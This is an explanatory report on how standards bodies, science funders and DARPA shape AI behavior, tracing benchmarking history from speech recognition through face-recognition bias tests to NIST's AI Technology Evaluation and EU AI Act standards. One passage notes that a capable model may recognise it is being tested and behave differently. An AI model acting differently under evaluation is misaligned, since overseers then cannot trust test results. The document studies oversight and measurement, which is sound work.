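# How standards bodies, science funders and defense research divide agenda-setting power over AI behavior

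## Three kinds of institution and what each can decide about AI

Three kinds of institution outside the AI companies influence AI behavior: standards bodies, science funders and defense research agencies. "AI behavior" means what a system does or declines to do in use, such as flattering the user or deleting a folder without checking first, rather than how its makers built it. Standards bodies write agreed technical specifications and measurement methods. They include ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards institutes; CEN and CENELEC, which do similar work for Europe; and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency with no regulatory power. Science funders such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) give grants to researchers, mostly at universities. DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays outside teams to reach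 technical goals set by its own staff.

These institutions influence which AI behaviors people measure, study or require, and which they neglect, but none of them writes the instructions that a commercial chatbot follows. Political scientists have argued about this kind of agenda-setting since the early 1960s.

### Power that leaves no decision behind

In the early 1960s, American political scientists often studied power by looking at decisions, asking who proposed a policy, who vetoed it and who got their way. Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), was the leading example. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method captures only half of the subject, because people also exercise power when they sustain values and procedural rules that keep an issue from coming up at all. The more skillfully they do this, the less it shows in any particular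 decision. Bachrach and Baratz later called this "nondecision-making".

Their best illustration concerns a New Haven citizens' commission, the CAC, and the city's mayor, Richard Lee. The commission neither initiated nor vetoed any of Lee's actual proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the same record fits a commission so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. (They added that people who dominate in this way need not be aware of it, if nobody has ever seriously challenged them.)

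Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which questions people take up and which never come to a decision. The second part is hard to study. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, faults them for failing to distinguish covert control from the ordinary bias of a community's habits, and for offering little help to empirical researchers. The objection is fair. A technical standard may omit a topic because a company lobbied against it or because nobody on the committee thought of it, and the finished text looks the same either way.

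*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes agenda-setting power over AI as concentrated in large technology companies, influential standards bodies and platform owners. It argues that whoever defines "harm" or "acceptable" also sets the limits of legitimate debate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims of artificial general intelligence, separates four jobs that people tend to lump together: writing a benchmark, setting the passing score, certifying the result, and attaching consequences to it. Different parties can do each job, and a body that does only one may still have a lot of influence, particularly if it writes the benchmark.

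### Companies write the direct rules

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Model Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. The revision of October 29, 2026 groups the rules under five values. OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and trains models to respect its boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the room that leaves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. A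 small set of "root-level" rules ranks above these defaults and can come only from the Spec itself.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude models. Anthropic ranks four properties in order of priority when they conflict: broad safety (not undermining appropriate human oversight), ethics, the company's more specific guidelines, and helpfulness. Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic trains later models on that material. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust its defaults within Anthropic's limits. The constitution covers the general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it. This matters for customers with such uses, including the military.

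Both companies concede that their models' behavior falls short of the text. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, Constantin notes, and Anthropic warns readers to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality. Both also invite outside views, though each company makes the decisions itself. Anthropic consulted experts while drafting, and OpenAI has asked members of the public where they disagree. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as part of an effort to let more people understand and help shape AI.

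That leaves the three institutions with mostly indirect routes. They can test models, since companies tune their models toward tests whose results other people will read. They can also fund methods that a company may later adopt. Under European law, regulators presume that a product meets a law's requirements if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Governments also buy AI, and a large customer can press for its own terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, as a University of Oxford commentary recounts.

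### The instruments

A technical standard is a document of numbered clauses in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Experts draft it in committee, then circulate it for comment and a vote. It is voluntary until a law or contract makes it binding. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for example, is a draft on how AI systems should keep logs. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC wrote it and sent it to CEN's members for enquiry in May 2026. If it becomes a European standard, the national members must give it the status of a national standard.

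A conformity assessment checks whether a product or an organization meets stated requirements. Either an outside body or the maker may carry it out. The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before a company puts a "high-risk" AI system on the market, such as one that screens job applicants. For most high-risk systems, the company may do the assessment itself.

A grant call is a published invitation to propose research. It states the topic, the money available and the criteria for judging proposals, but leaves the method and the answer open. Researchers propose their own questions, other researchers review the proposals, and a program officer at the agency recommends which to fund.

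A defense research program is narrower. At DARPA, the program manager who proposes and runs it describes a capability that does not yet exist, divides the work into phases and sets measurable targets for each. Teams compete for contracts, and a team that misses its targets can lose its funding before the program ends.

| Institution | Instrument | Whom it binds | Who takes part | Typical time scale | To whom it answers |
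|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Technical standard or measurement method, which a conformity assessment may then apply | Nobody by itself; companies, once a law or contract relies on it | Experts from companies, national institutes and governments, with some from universities and civil society | Years; about 26 months from project start to public enquiry for the European logging draft | ISO, CEN and CENELEC: their national members, and for harmonised standards also the European Commission. NIST: the Commerce Department and Congress |
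| Grant agency | Grant call and award | Recipients, who must do roughly the work they proposed | Academic applicants and reviewers, program officers | Six months to a year to choose projects, then usually three to five years of research | NSF: its director and governing board, the president and Congress |
| Defense research agency | Program with phases and measured targets, carried out under contract | The teams under contract | Program manager, company and university teams, independent testers | Usually three to five years | DARPA: its director, the Pentagon's leadership and Congress |

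The figure for logging covers the 26 months from the project's start in March 2024 to the draft of May 2026. The start date comes from the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards institute. Anthropic replaced its entire constitution during that time. A standards committee that tried to track company rulebooks clause by clause would always be behind, which is one reason for committees to write about processes and evidence instead.

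### "Stop and ask a person when unsure"

The differences are easier to see if we follow one behavior through all the instruments. Suppose people want an AI agent to stop and ask a person when it is unsure what to do.

AI companies already have rules on when a model should check with the user. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the 2026 version as saying that the model should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should ask for clarification where there is "genuine ambiguity", and should preferably raise concerns before a task begins, as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather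 than stop halfway through. The words "appropriate" and "genuine" leave the model to judge which cases qualify. That may be the right choice for a company training a capable model, but assessors and test teams need criteria they can check.

A little arithmetic helps to show what there is to check. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent has understood the instruction correctly, $L$ the loss if it acts on a misunderstanding, and $c$ the cost of interrupting someone. If the person's answer settles the matter, the agent should ask whenever

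$$(1-p)L > c.$$

If wrongly deleting a folder loses 1,000 minutes of work and asking a question takes two minutes, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure that the deletion is right. When the worst possible mistake is a misplaced comma, it should almost never ask.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment until October 7, 2026. According to DIN, the draft covers requirements and guidance, primarily for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. An invented clause in that style might read: "The system shall suspend an action and request a decision from the designated person when its confidence falls below the documented threshold."

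An assessor can check that clause by confirming that the threshold exists and running a demonstration to see whether the system pauses. But the clause mentions only $p$. A provider could document a threshold of 90%, and an agent with 95% confidence would then delete the folder, at an expected loss of 50 minutes, when asking would have taken two. Drafters could add a rule about severity, but a text for every sector can't list what counts as severe in each. The clause also relies on the system's stated confidence, so a system that is confidently wrong never pauses and still complies. The arrangement favors the provider, because the committee writes the measure but the provider picks the threshold and, in many cases, certifies the result.

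ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft international standard on the same subject, offers only guidance. A company could skip the pause and still follow a document that says "should" instead of "shall".

A science funder could pose the problem as a **research question in a grant call**. An invented example is "How can a learning system recognize that it has misunderstood a request, and how should it weigh an interruption against an error?" This question involves $p$, $L$ and $c$, and a good team might discover that the formula itself is wrong, for instance because people give worse answers the more often a machine interrupts them. But a team can meet the terms of the grant in full by studying a small model in a simulated kitchen and publishing the results. No company has to read the paper, and nobody sets a passing score, so the question can stay open for as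 long as the agency finds it interesting.

A defense program manager might set a measured target: "By month 18, the system requests help in at least 90% of ambiguous cases and in no more than 5% of clear ones." This is the most demanding of the three versions because a team has to build a system that works on cases it hasn't seen. But a system can meet the target and still ask mostly questions it didn't need to ask. If one task in a hundred is ambiguous, then among 1,000 tasks a system that just meets the target asks about nine of the ten ambiguous ones and about 50 of the 990 clear ones. Roughly five questions in six are pointless, and a busy operator will probably start approving them without reading them.

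The target also covers only the kinds of ambiguity the testers thought to include, and a capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI has tried to address part of that problem in its new Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, by instructing the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation.

### When a priority enters and when it is lost

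A safety priority is a wish that some AI behavior become more common, less common or better understood. It *enters* an institution when a document the institution acts through (a standard, a grant call, a program's targets, a contract) names the behavior and requires someone to respond to it. For example, an assessor may have to check it, or an applicant may have to address it. A supportive mention in a preamble or press release doesn't count.

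A priority *is lost* when a later document in a chain drops it, weakens it from a requirement to a recommendation, or replaces it with a measure that a system can satisfy without showing the intended behavior. For example, if a program replaced the target above with a count of questions asked, an agent could score well by asking at random, and "stop and ask" would be lost.

These definitions rely on documents because of the 1975 objection. Someone who claims that an institution kept a priority out needs a record that somebody proposed it, such as a comment from a public enquiry or a rejected draft. This approach undercounts the priorities that were kept out. If Mayor Lee did hold back whatever the commission would have opposed, he left no rejected proposals for anyone to find, and a researcher who expects reviewers to dislike a topic may never write the application.

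A loss in the written rules may also leave a system's behavior unchanged. In the 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This is a partial loss by the definition above. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also cites an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Checking this would require testing OpenAI's models under both versions of the rule.

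## How a test score becomes a research goal in speech, translation and face recognition

Government testing of AI systems took its present form after a collapse in funding. The first public demonstration of machine translation, in 1954, set off a boom that Church and Rau (1995), in *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing*, cite as an example of the danger of excessive optimism. The boom ended in 1966 with a report by the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by the Bell Laboratories executive John Pierce. After the report, the US government stopped funding machine translation. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, notes that the committee also recommended basic research in computational linguistics instead, and compared its challenges to those of particle physics.

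Pierce was blunter in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He thought researchers kept building elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned much from them: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He also argued that a general speech typewriter was impossible unless the machine had roughly the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker, so engineers should wait for the science.

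Liberman judges that Pierce's letter had an even more devastating effect than the ALPAC report, although Pierce did not run a funding agency. Most American companies and universities left speech recognition or kept to very limited problems, such as recognizing isolated words from one known speaker. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based partly on interviews, dates the funding drought in computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, with one more attempt at speech recognition during that period.

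IBM was an exception. Fred Jelinek joined its speech group in 1972 and compared rival algorithms on fixed training and test recordings, using a score that a computer could calculate. He did not follow Pierce's advice to wait, but his method addressed Pierce's complaint about experiments.

### Funding returns with a test attached

DARPA had funded a few elite AI laboratories generously and had checked very little of their work. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study, senior language researchers remember "patient money" that came without required deliverables. One recalls that the performance measure was "Oh my God it does that?" According to a DARPA-commissioned history of a 1980s computing initiative, cited by Koch and Peterson, program managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and watched the presenters for nervousness and "perspiration" instead.

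In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Teams would compete for the highest accuracy on data they had never seen, the winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne, who had just come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, started a new speech program along these lines in 1986 and held the first contest in 1987. (Liberman traces part of the idea to Jelinek's efforts to share data with researchers outside IBM. Both accounts may be right.)

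Skeptics in the Pentagon replied that you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure, and researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. But Wayne probably couldn't have gotten any other kind of speech program funded at the time, and a shared numerical test at least made it hard to exaggerate.

Only two systems competed in 1987. According to Koch and Peterson, Carnegie Mellon University entered one built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which estimates from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

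### From shared recordings to funding decisions

Liberman uses the term "common task method" for research organized around shared data, a hidden test set and one published score. Most people now call it benchmarking.

DARPA begins by choosing a problem and dividing it into tasks small enough to measure. Every team receives the same training data, which for speech means recordings with correct transcripts. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) recounts how a shortage of such data held the field back, and how the Linguistic Data Consortium started work in 1992 to fix that. In the same year, NIST and DARPA extended the method to text search with the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). NIST's Donna Harman wanted a million documents of half a dozen kinds, when most groups worked with hundreds or thousands. In Language Log's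 *TREC* (2025), Liberman remembers a scramble for archives, which arrived mostly as truckloads of magnetic tape. The finished collection held 1,077,909 documents, and 28 groups took part.

NIST holds back a second set of data that no team has seen. Teams run their systems on it and submit the output. This catches systems that have only memorized their training material and researchers who have adjusted a system until it gets the known answers right.

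Next, NIST scores every entry with the same program. It also has to decide which corrections to accept after the other scores are out, and a neutral agency can do that with less suspicion than a competitor could. NIST (2000) published results for a test on telephone conversations on April 5, 2000, and had reached release 1.4 by May 11. BBN's entry had a bug, so NIST relabeled that result "bbn1-bug" and added a corrected run. AT&T had made a mistake with one conversation and also resubmitted, so NIST had to recompute a combined entry that used both companies' output.

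NIST then publishes the scores side by side. A losing team can see how far behind it is and, because teams share their methods, copy whatever worked.

Finally, DARPA decides on funding. In the long run, the record of improvement mattered more than the winner's prize. Liberman thinks the method's most important advantage was perhaps its proof of gradual progress, which DARPA could use to justify decades of stable funding even without a product that everybody wanted.

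DARPA and NIST divided three of the four roles distinguished earlier. DARPA chose the tasks and attached the consequences, and NIST certified the results. Nobody set a passing score, because systems can be ranked without one. Ranking suits research, where the aim is to keep improving, but the top-ranked system can still be unfit for use.

The score became a goal in its own right once researchers could calculate it themselves. People who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, and many groups joined in without DARPA funding. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and resources to make the method the norm in AI research. By the time major machine learning conferences expected a top benchmark result from most papers, a change Koch and Peterson describe, DARPA could influence researchers it had never funded.

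### What the error rate counts

Speech researchers settled on the word error rate in the early 1980s. A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct reference transcript and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. The rate can exceed 100% if a system inserts enough words that nobody said.

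*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the best system in NIST's main test had an error rate of 13.5%, a sixth lower than the 16.2% of a year earlier. Among faster systems, which had to finish within ten times the length of the recording, the best rate was 16.1%. By 2020 one system had reached 1.4% on LibriSpeech, a set of recorded audiobooks.

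These figures do not form a single curve, because a book read aloud is much easier to transcribe than an argument in a meeting. In NIST's 2007 test on meetings, with distant microphones and up to four people talking at once, the best systems still had an error rate of roughly 40%. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a history of the tests from 2002 to 2009, shows the agency adding Mandarin and Arabic, then concentrating on English meetings from 2005. NIST also introduced separate tasks, such as working out who spoke when. It could redirect the field by changing the recordings while keeping the same scoring formula.

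The formula gives every word equal weight. Suppose an operator says "do not open the valve", which has five words. One system drops "not" and produces "do open the valve". Another drops "the" and produces "do not open valve". Each has made one deletion, so each has an error rate of 1/5, or 20%, though only the first has reversed the order. A third system might write "do not open valves", with one deletion and one substitution. It ranks last with an error rate of 40%, even though its transcript would be safer to follow than the first system's.

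Researchers have long known that an average error rate can hide the errors that matter most. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021) compares two voicemail systems. One has a 3% error rate but gets every phone number wrong, and the other has a 3.5% error rate but makes almost no mistakes on phone numbers. Almost any customer would choose the second. The paper recommends calculating separate error rates for the words that matter in a given use, and reporting the worst cases along with the average. *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2009) had gone further and proposed a research program on rare but important words, which systems tend to replace, with too much confidence, with common words that sound similar. The program's goal was a system that reliably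 detects when it does not know a word, which is close to the "stop and ask" behavior discussed earlier. Baker and colleagues credited NIST's benchmarks and DARPA's evaluations with much of the field's progress, but wanted scoring to cover this ability.

Translation needs a different measure, because a sentence has many acceptable translations. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, became the usual automatic measure. It counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with one or more human translations, and penalizes output that is too short. NIST's *Past Projects* lists an open series of machine translation tests that ran from 2000 to 2015. It also lists evaluations for DARPA programs on foreign speech and on images of foreign text.

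BLEU can also give the same score to a translation that reverses the meaning and one that only drops an article. If the human translation is "do not open the valve", then "do open the valve" and "do not open valve" each share all four of their single words with it, two of their three word pairs and one of their two triples. They are also equally long, so they tie. A developer who wanted systems to preserve negation would have to add a test for it, and then give other developers a reason to care about the result.

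### Whether scoring narrowed AI research

Koch and Peterson argue that this way of keeping score eventually made AI research a "monoculture". In most sciences, researchers spend years weighing several qualities of a result, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and how well it explains something. Benchmarking replaces this slow debate with a single measure, predictive accuracy. A young researcher who needs publications then does best by slightly improving the current top system.

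Koch and Peterson's main quantitative evidence is an estimate of publication rates for different machine learning techniques from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning, which trains large neural networks, took off in 2013, just after a neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals. Research on other techniques stayed flat, so its share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson also describe how early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data looked good. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these plots.

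*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticism, links the same narrowness to problems that accuracy scores don't measure, including privacy violations and high energy use.

The weak point in the argument is timing. Benchmarking spread in the late 1980s, but by Koch and Peterson's own account the next two decades were varied, with decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines all competing on accuracy. The field narrowed only when graphics chips and huge datasets let deep learning outperform the other methods, and when companies with both began to spend heavily. So benchmarking can't have been sufficient. The abstract of *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later preprint on the same history, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded what deep learning did best, and deep learning's opacity made it harder to judge research in other ways.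 That seems more plausible. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) also recounts how fashions in the field had changed repeatedly before benchmarking.

Defenders of scoring can point to the unreliable claims that researchers made before it. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Laboratories showed funders small demonstrations in artificial worlds, and it was hard to tell whether the methods would work on anything larger. Researchers sometimes declared a problem solved at the end of a grant and asked for money to work on a harder one. A hidden test makes such claims easy to check. It also gave an unfashionable method a fair chance in 1987, when theorists would probably have voted against it.

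*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts many criticisms of benchmarks, including that they perpetuate bias and give large technology companies an advantage. But it calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they drove progress even though researchers broke the statistical rule of locking the test data away.

Both sides are mostly arguing about methods, and the evidence only partly applies to AI behavior. Koch and Peterson show that researchers converged on the technique that scored best, but not that a benchmark for something such as admitting uncertainty would have failed. Their history suggests instead that a funder who created one and paid for results would have attracted many researchers.

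Government funders might now have less influence. Koch and Peterson estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, while the US government spent somewhat more than $6 billion on AI research. They quote Kenneth Church, who once directed language research at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying that "NIST no longer matters." AI companies now choose which benchmarks to highlight when they announce a model, and most of those benchmarks appear in only one company's announcements. Buyers who want to compare models must again rely on tests chosen by the sellers.

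### Face recognition scores by demographic group

Face recognition is the clearest case of a safety concern entering the research agenda through NIST's measurements. NIST had tested commercial face recognition since 2000, using algorithms that developers submitted voluntarily, and overall accuracy was improving quickly. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing sex is a different task from recognizing a face, so the study did not show whether face recognition had the same problem.

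In December 2019 NIST's Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (NISTIR 8280). They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs came from US government collections of mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and border crossing photographs. Records of age, sex, and race or country of birth let them calculate error rates for each group.

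An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. NIST held the threshold constant and compared the groups. False negative rates often differed by less than a factor of three, while false positive rates commonly differed by a factor of ten to more than a hundred.

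Suppose error rates differ between groups by a factor of a hundred, and an agency sets a threshold at which one impostor in 10,000 gets through in the group with the fewest errors. At the same threshold, one in 100 gets through in the group with the most errors. An average over everyone could hide this difference, particularly if the second group is small.

For good-quality application photographs, false positives were highest among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest among Eastern Europeans. The pattern for East Asian faces reversed with several algorithms from China, which suggests that training data matters, though NIST did not investigate causes. American Indians had the highest rates in US mugshots. Women had more false positives than men, by a smaller margin. A few of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in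 false positives, so developers could not claim the problem was unavoidable.

NIST set no passing score and could not order developers to fix their systems. Amazon, then a prominent seller of face recognition to police, had not submitted its product for testing. In June 2020 IBM left the general-purpose face recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police. All three acted during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so it is hard to say how much the NIST results contributed.

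The effect on measurement is easier to trace. NIST went on to publish demographic results for individual algorithms, which developers could try to improve and customers could ask about. In 2023 a US Department of Homeland Security directive required testing of the department's face recognition systems for unintended bias. In 2024 ISO and its sister organization IEC published a standard on measuring how biometric performance varies across demographic groups. Within about six years, a concern raised by outside researchers had become part of a test, an agency's rules and an international standard.

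Publishing a difference in error rates does not determine how people use a system, however. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on the algorithm police used to search a national database of photographs. At one of the lower thresholds, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained that searches were producing far fewer leads. By the definition used earlier, the test made reducing bias a priority, and police leaders dropped it when they lowered the threshold again.

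### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST still runs tests of the older kind. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference TREC 2025* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) reports on the latest completed round of the text search series. The same NIST division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August as the start of testing.

AITE has two kinds of participants. Data providers supply an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit AI models, which NIST runs on the hidden data in an isolated environment. In its road map, NIST (2026) explains that the data is hidden mainly because public test data can end up in a model's training data, and the score then means little. NIST also plans to handle sensitive but unclassified government data. It will publish a leaderboard with each model's name,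 its scores and the uncertainty in them.

This keeps the hidden test, common scoring and public ranking of the 1980s, but drops the shared training data and the grant for the winner. Companies bring NIST models they have already trained, and their reward is information and publicity.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, all of which ask a model to read an image and answer in text:

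| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that confine single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The third measure comes closest to solving the valve problem. A detection cost function usually gives separate weights to missed events and false alarms, so a missed fire can count for more than a needless call to the fire department. Whoever sets the weights decides how many needless calls are as bad as one missed fire. Word error rate also reflects a judgment of this kind, because it treats all errors as equally bad.

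NIST's descriptions of AITE emphasize performance on useful tasks, and none of the three tests measures whether a model deceives its user, refuses a dangerous request or asks for help when unsure. It is therefore a stretch for Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) to describe AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis". NIST does use the words "safe and trustworthy" to introduce its whole list of evaluation series, including AITE, but the only individual description that repeats them is for a different program, ARIA.

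AITE is also still very small. It started with results from a single example model. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. It hopes to reach hundreds of tests in four phases, with no fixed dates.

The rules would let a university or a safety organization propose a test of behavior, which makes AITE more open than a DARPA contest in which the program manager chose the task. But in the early phases NIST will select data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add. A set of labeled images is easy to add, while a test of whether an agent stops before deleting the wrong folder needs a simulated computer, a person or program to answer the agent's questions, and some agreement about which interruptions were worth making.

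## How a technical standard for AI is written and gains legal force

NIST can't make anyone act on the scores it publishes, but in the European Union a technical standard can gain legal force. This first happened under the AI Act in October 2026, with EN 18286, a standard on quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to July 12, 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to October 14. As of early December, EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard that the Commission has cited.

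Since 1985, European legislators have written "essential requirements" into law and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission explains this approach in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For example, the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, and a committee of experts then works out what a company has to do to meet that requirement.

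### The Commission's request

The European Commission sets most of the agenda before experts start drafting, because it chooses the topics. It adopted its first standardisation request on AI, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. M/613 followed in June 2025, with the same scope, new deadlines and wording that matched the final Act. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten topics: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

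All ten concern high-risk systems, so a chatbot that flatters its users is outside the request unless somebody builds it into a high-risk product. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's scientists, confirms that the request leaves out the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The standards should still work for a high-risk system that contains such a model.

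CEN and CENELEC are private organizations, and they can refuse a request before work on a standard begins. They accepted M/593 and gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021.

### Drafting, enquiry and vote

Experts join JTC 21 by applying to a national standards body, and working groups write the drafts. The convenor of working group 2, which wrote EN 18286, comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small companies. Working group members have the most freedom to add a requirement because they write the first draft. They also have to reach consensus, so a stubborn minority can soften a "shall" to a "should" or delay a text for months. The Joint Research Centre found in 2024 that disputes over the scope of new projects were already "testing the limits" of the committees' decision-making.

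Commission officials attend the meetings too. In February 2026 seven were registered as "European Counsellors", five of them from the unit of the Commission's AI Office that supervises the Act. They don't vote or draft, but they can warn the experts that a clause will not qualify for citation. If drafters drop a clause after a quiet warning, they leave no record of it. Officials have also intervened more openly. In February 2025 about a dozen reviewed every draft and complained about the level of detail, the structure of the standards and how the drafts fitted together.

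The next step is the public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national standards body. The draft's catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows that it went to enquiry on October 30, 2025. A consumer group or a rival company can propose a new requirement, but the committee decides what to do with it.

The national bodies then hold a formal vote, in which they can accept or reject the text but cannot change it. Companies and charities have no vote of their own. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the vote on EN 18286 closed on June 11, 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on July 30.

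### Assessment, citation and the presumption of conformity

A published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it. Officials first assess it against a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text should fit the legislation, its tests should be reproducible, and its wording should leave "no room for arbitrary choices". The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that fails, but it accepts that it has no power to interfere with the technical content. It can instead write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

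Citation brings the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes in its public Q&A on AI standards as a shift in the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator suspects that the maker of a hiring tool manages quality badly. If the maker follows EN 18286, the regulator has to show that it still doesn't satisfy the Act, whereas a maker that uses its own methods has to explain from the beginning how they satisfy it.

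Following the standard remains voluntary, but the alternatives can be expensive. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who chairs the AIQI Consortium, gives the example of radio equipment. He writes that until the Commission cited cybersecurity standards for it in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an outside assessor rather than doing the assessment themselves. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organizations developing AI, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

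Member states and the European Parliament can still object to a standard after the Commission cites it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Missed deadlines and a smaller drafting group

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to adopt all the standards. In September 2024 they reported significant delays, and the following spring Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported that the work would run into 2026. The committee's own presentation to EU governments, Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives August 2026 as the new deadline. That was also the month in which most of the high-risk duties were due to start, so companies would have had no time to prepare. (A copy of the June 2025 request gives August 31, 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted it.)

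The committee blamed the delay on the difficulty of the subject, the time that consensus takes and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. Standards can be slow in other fields too. Smith notes that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

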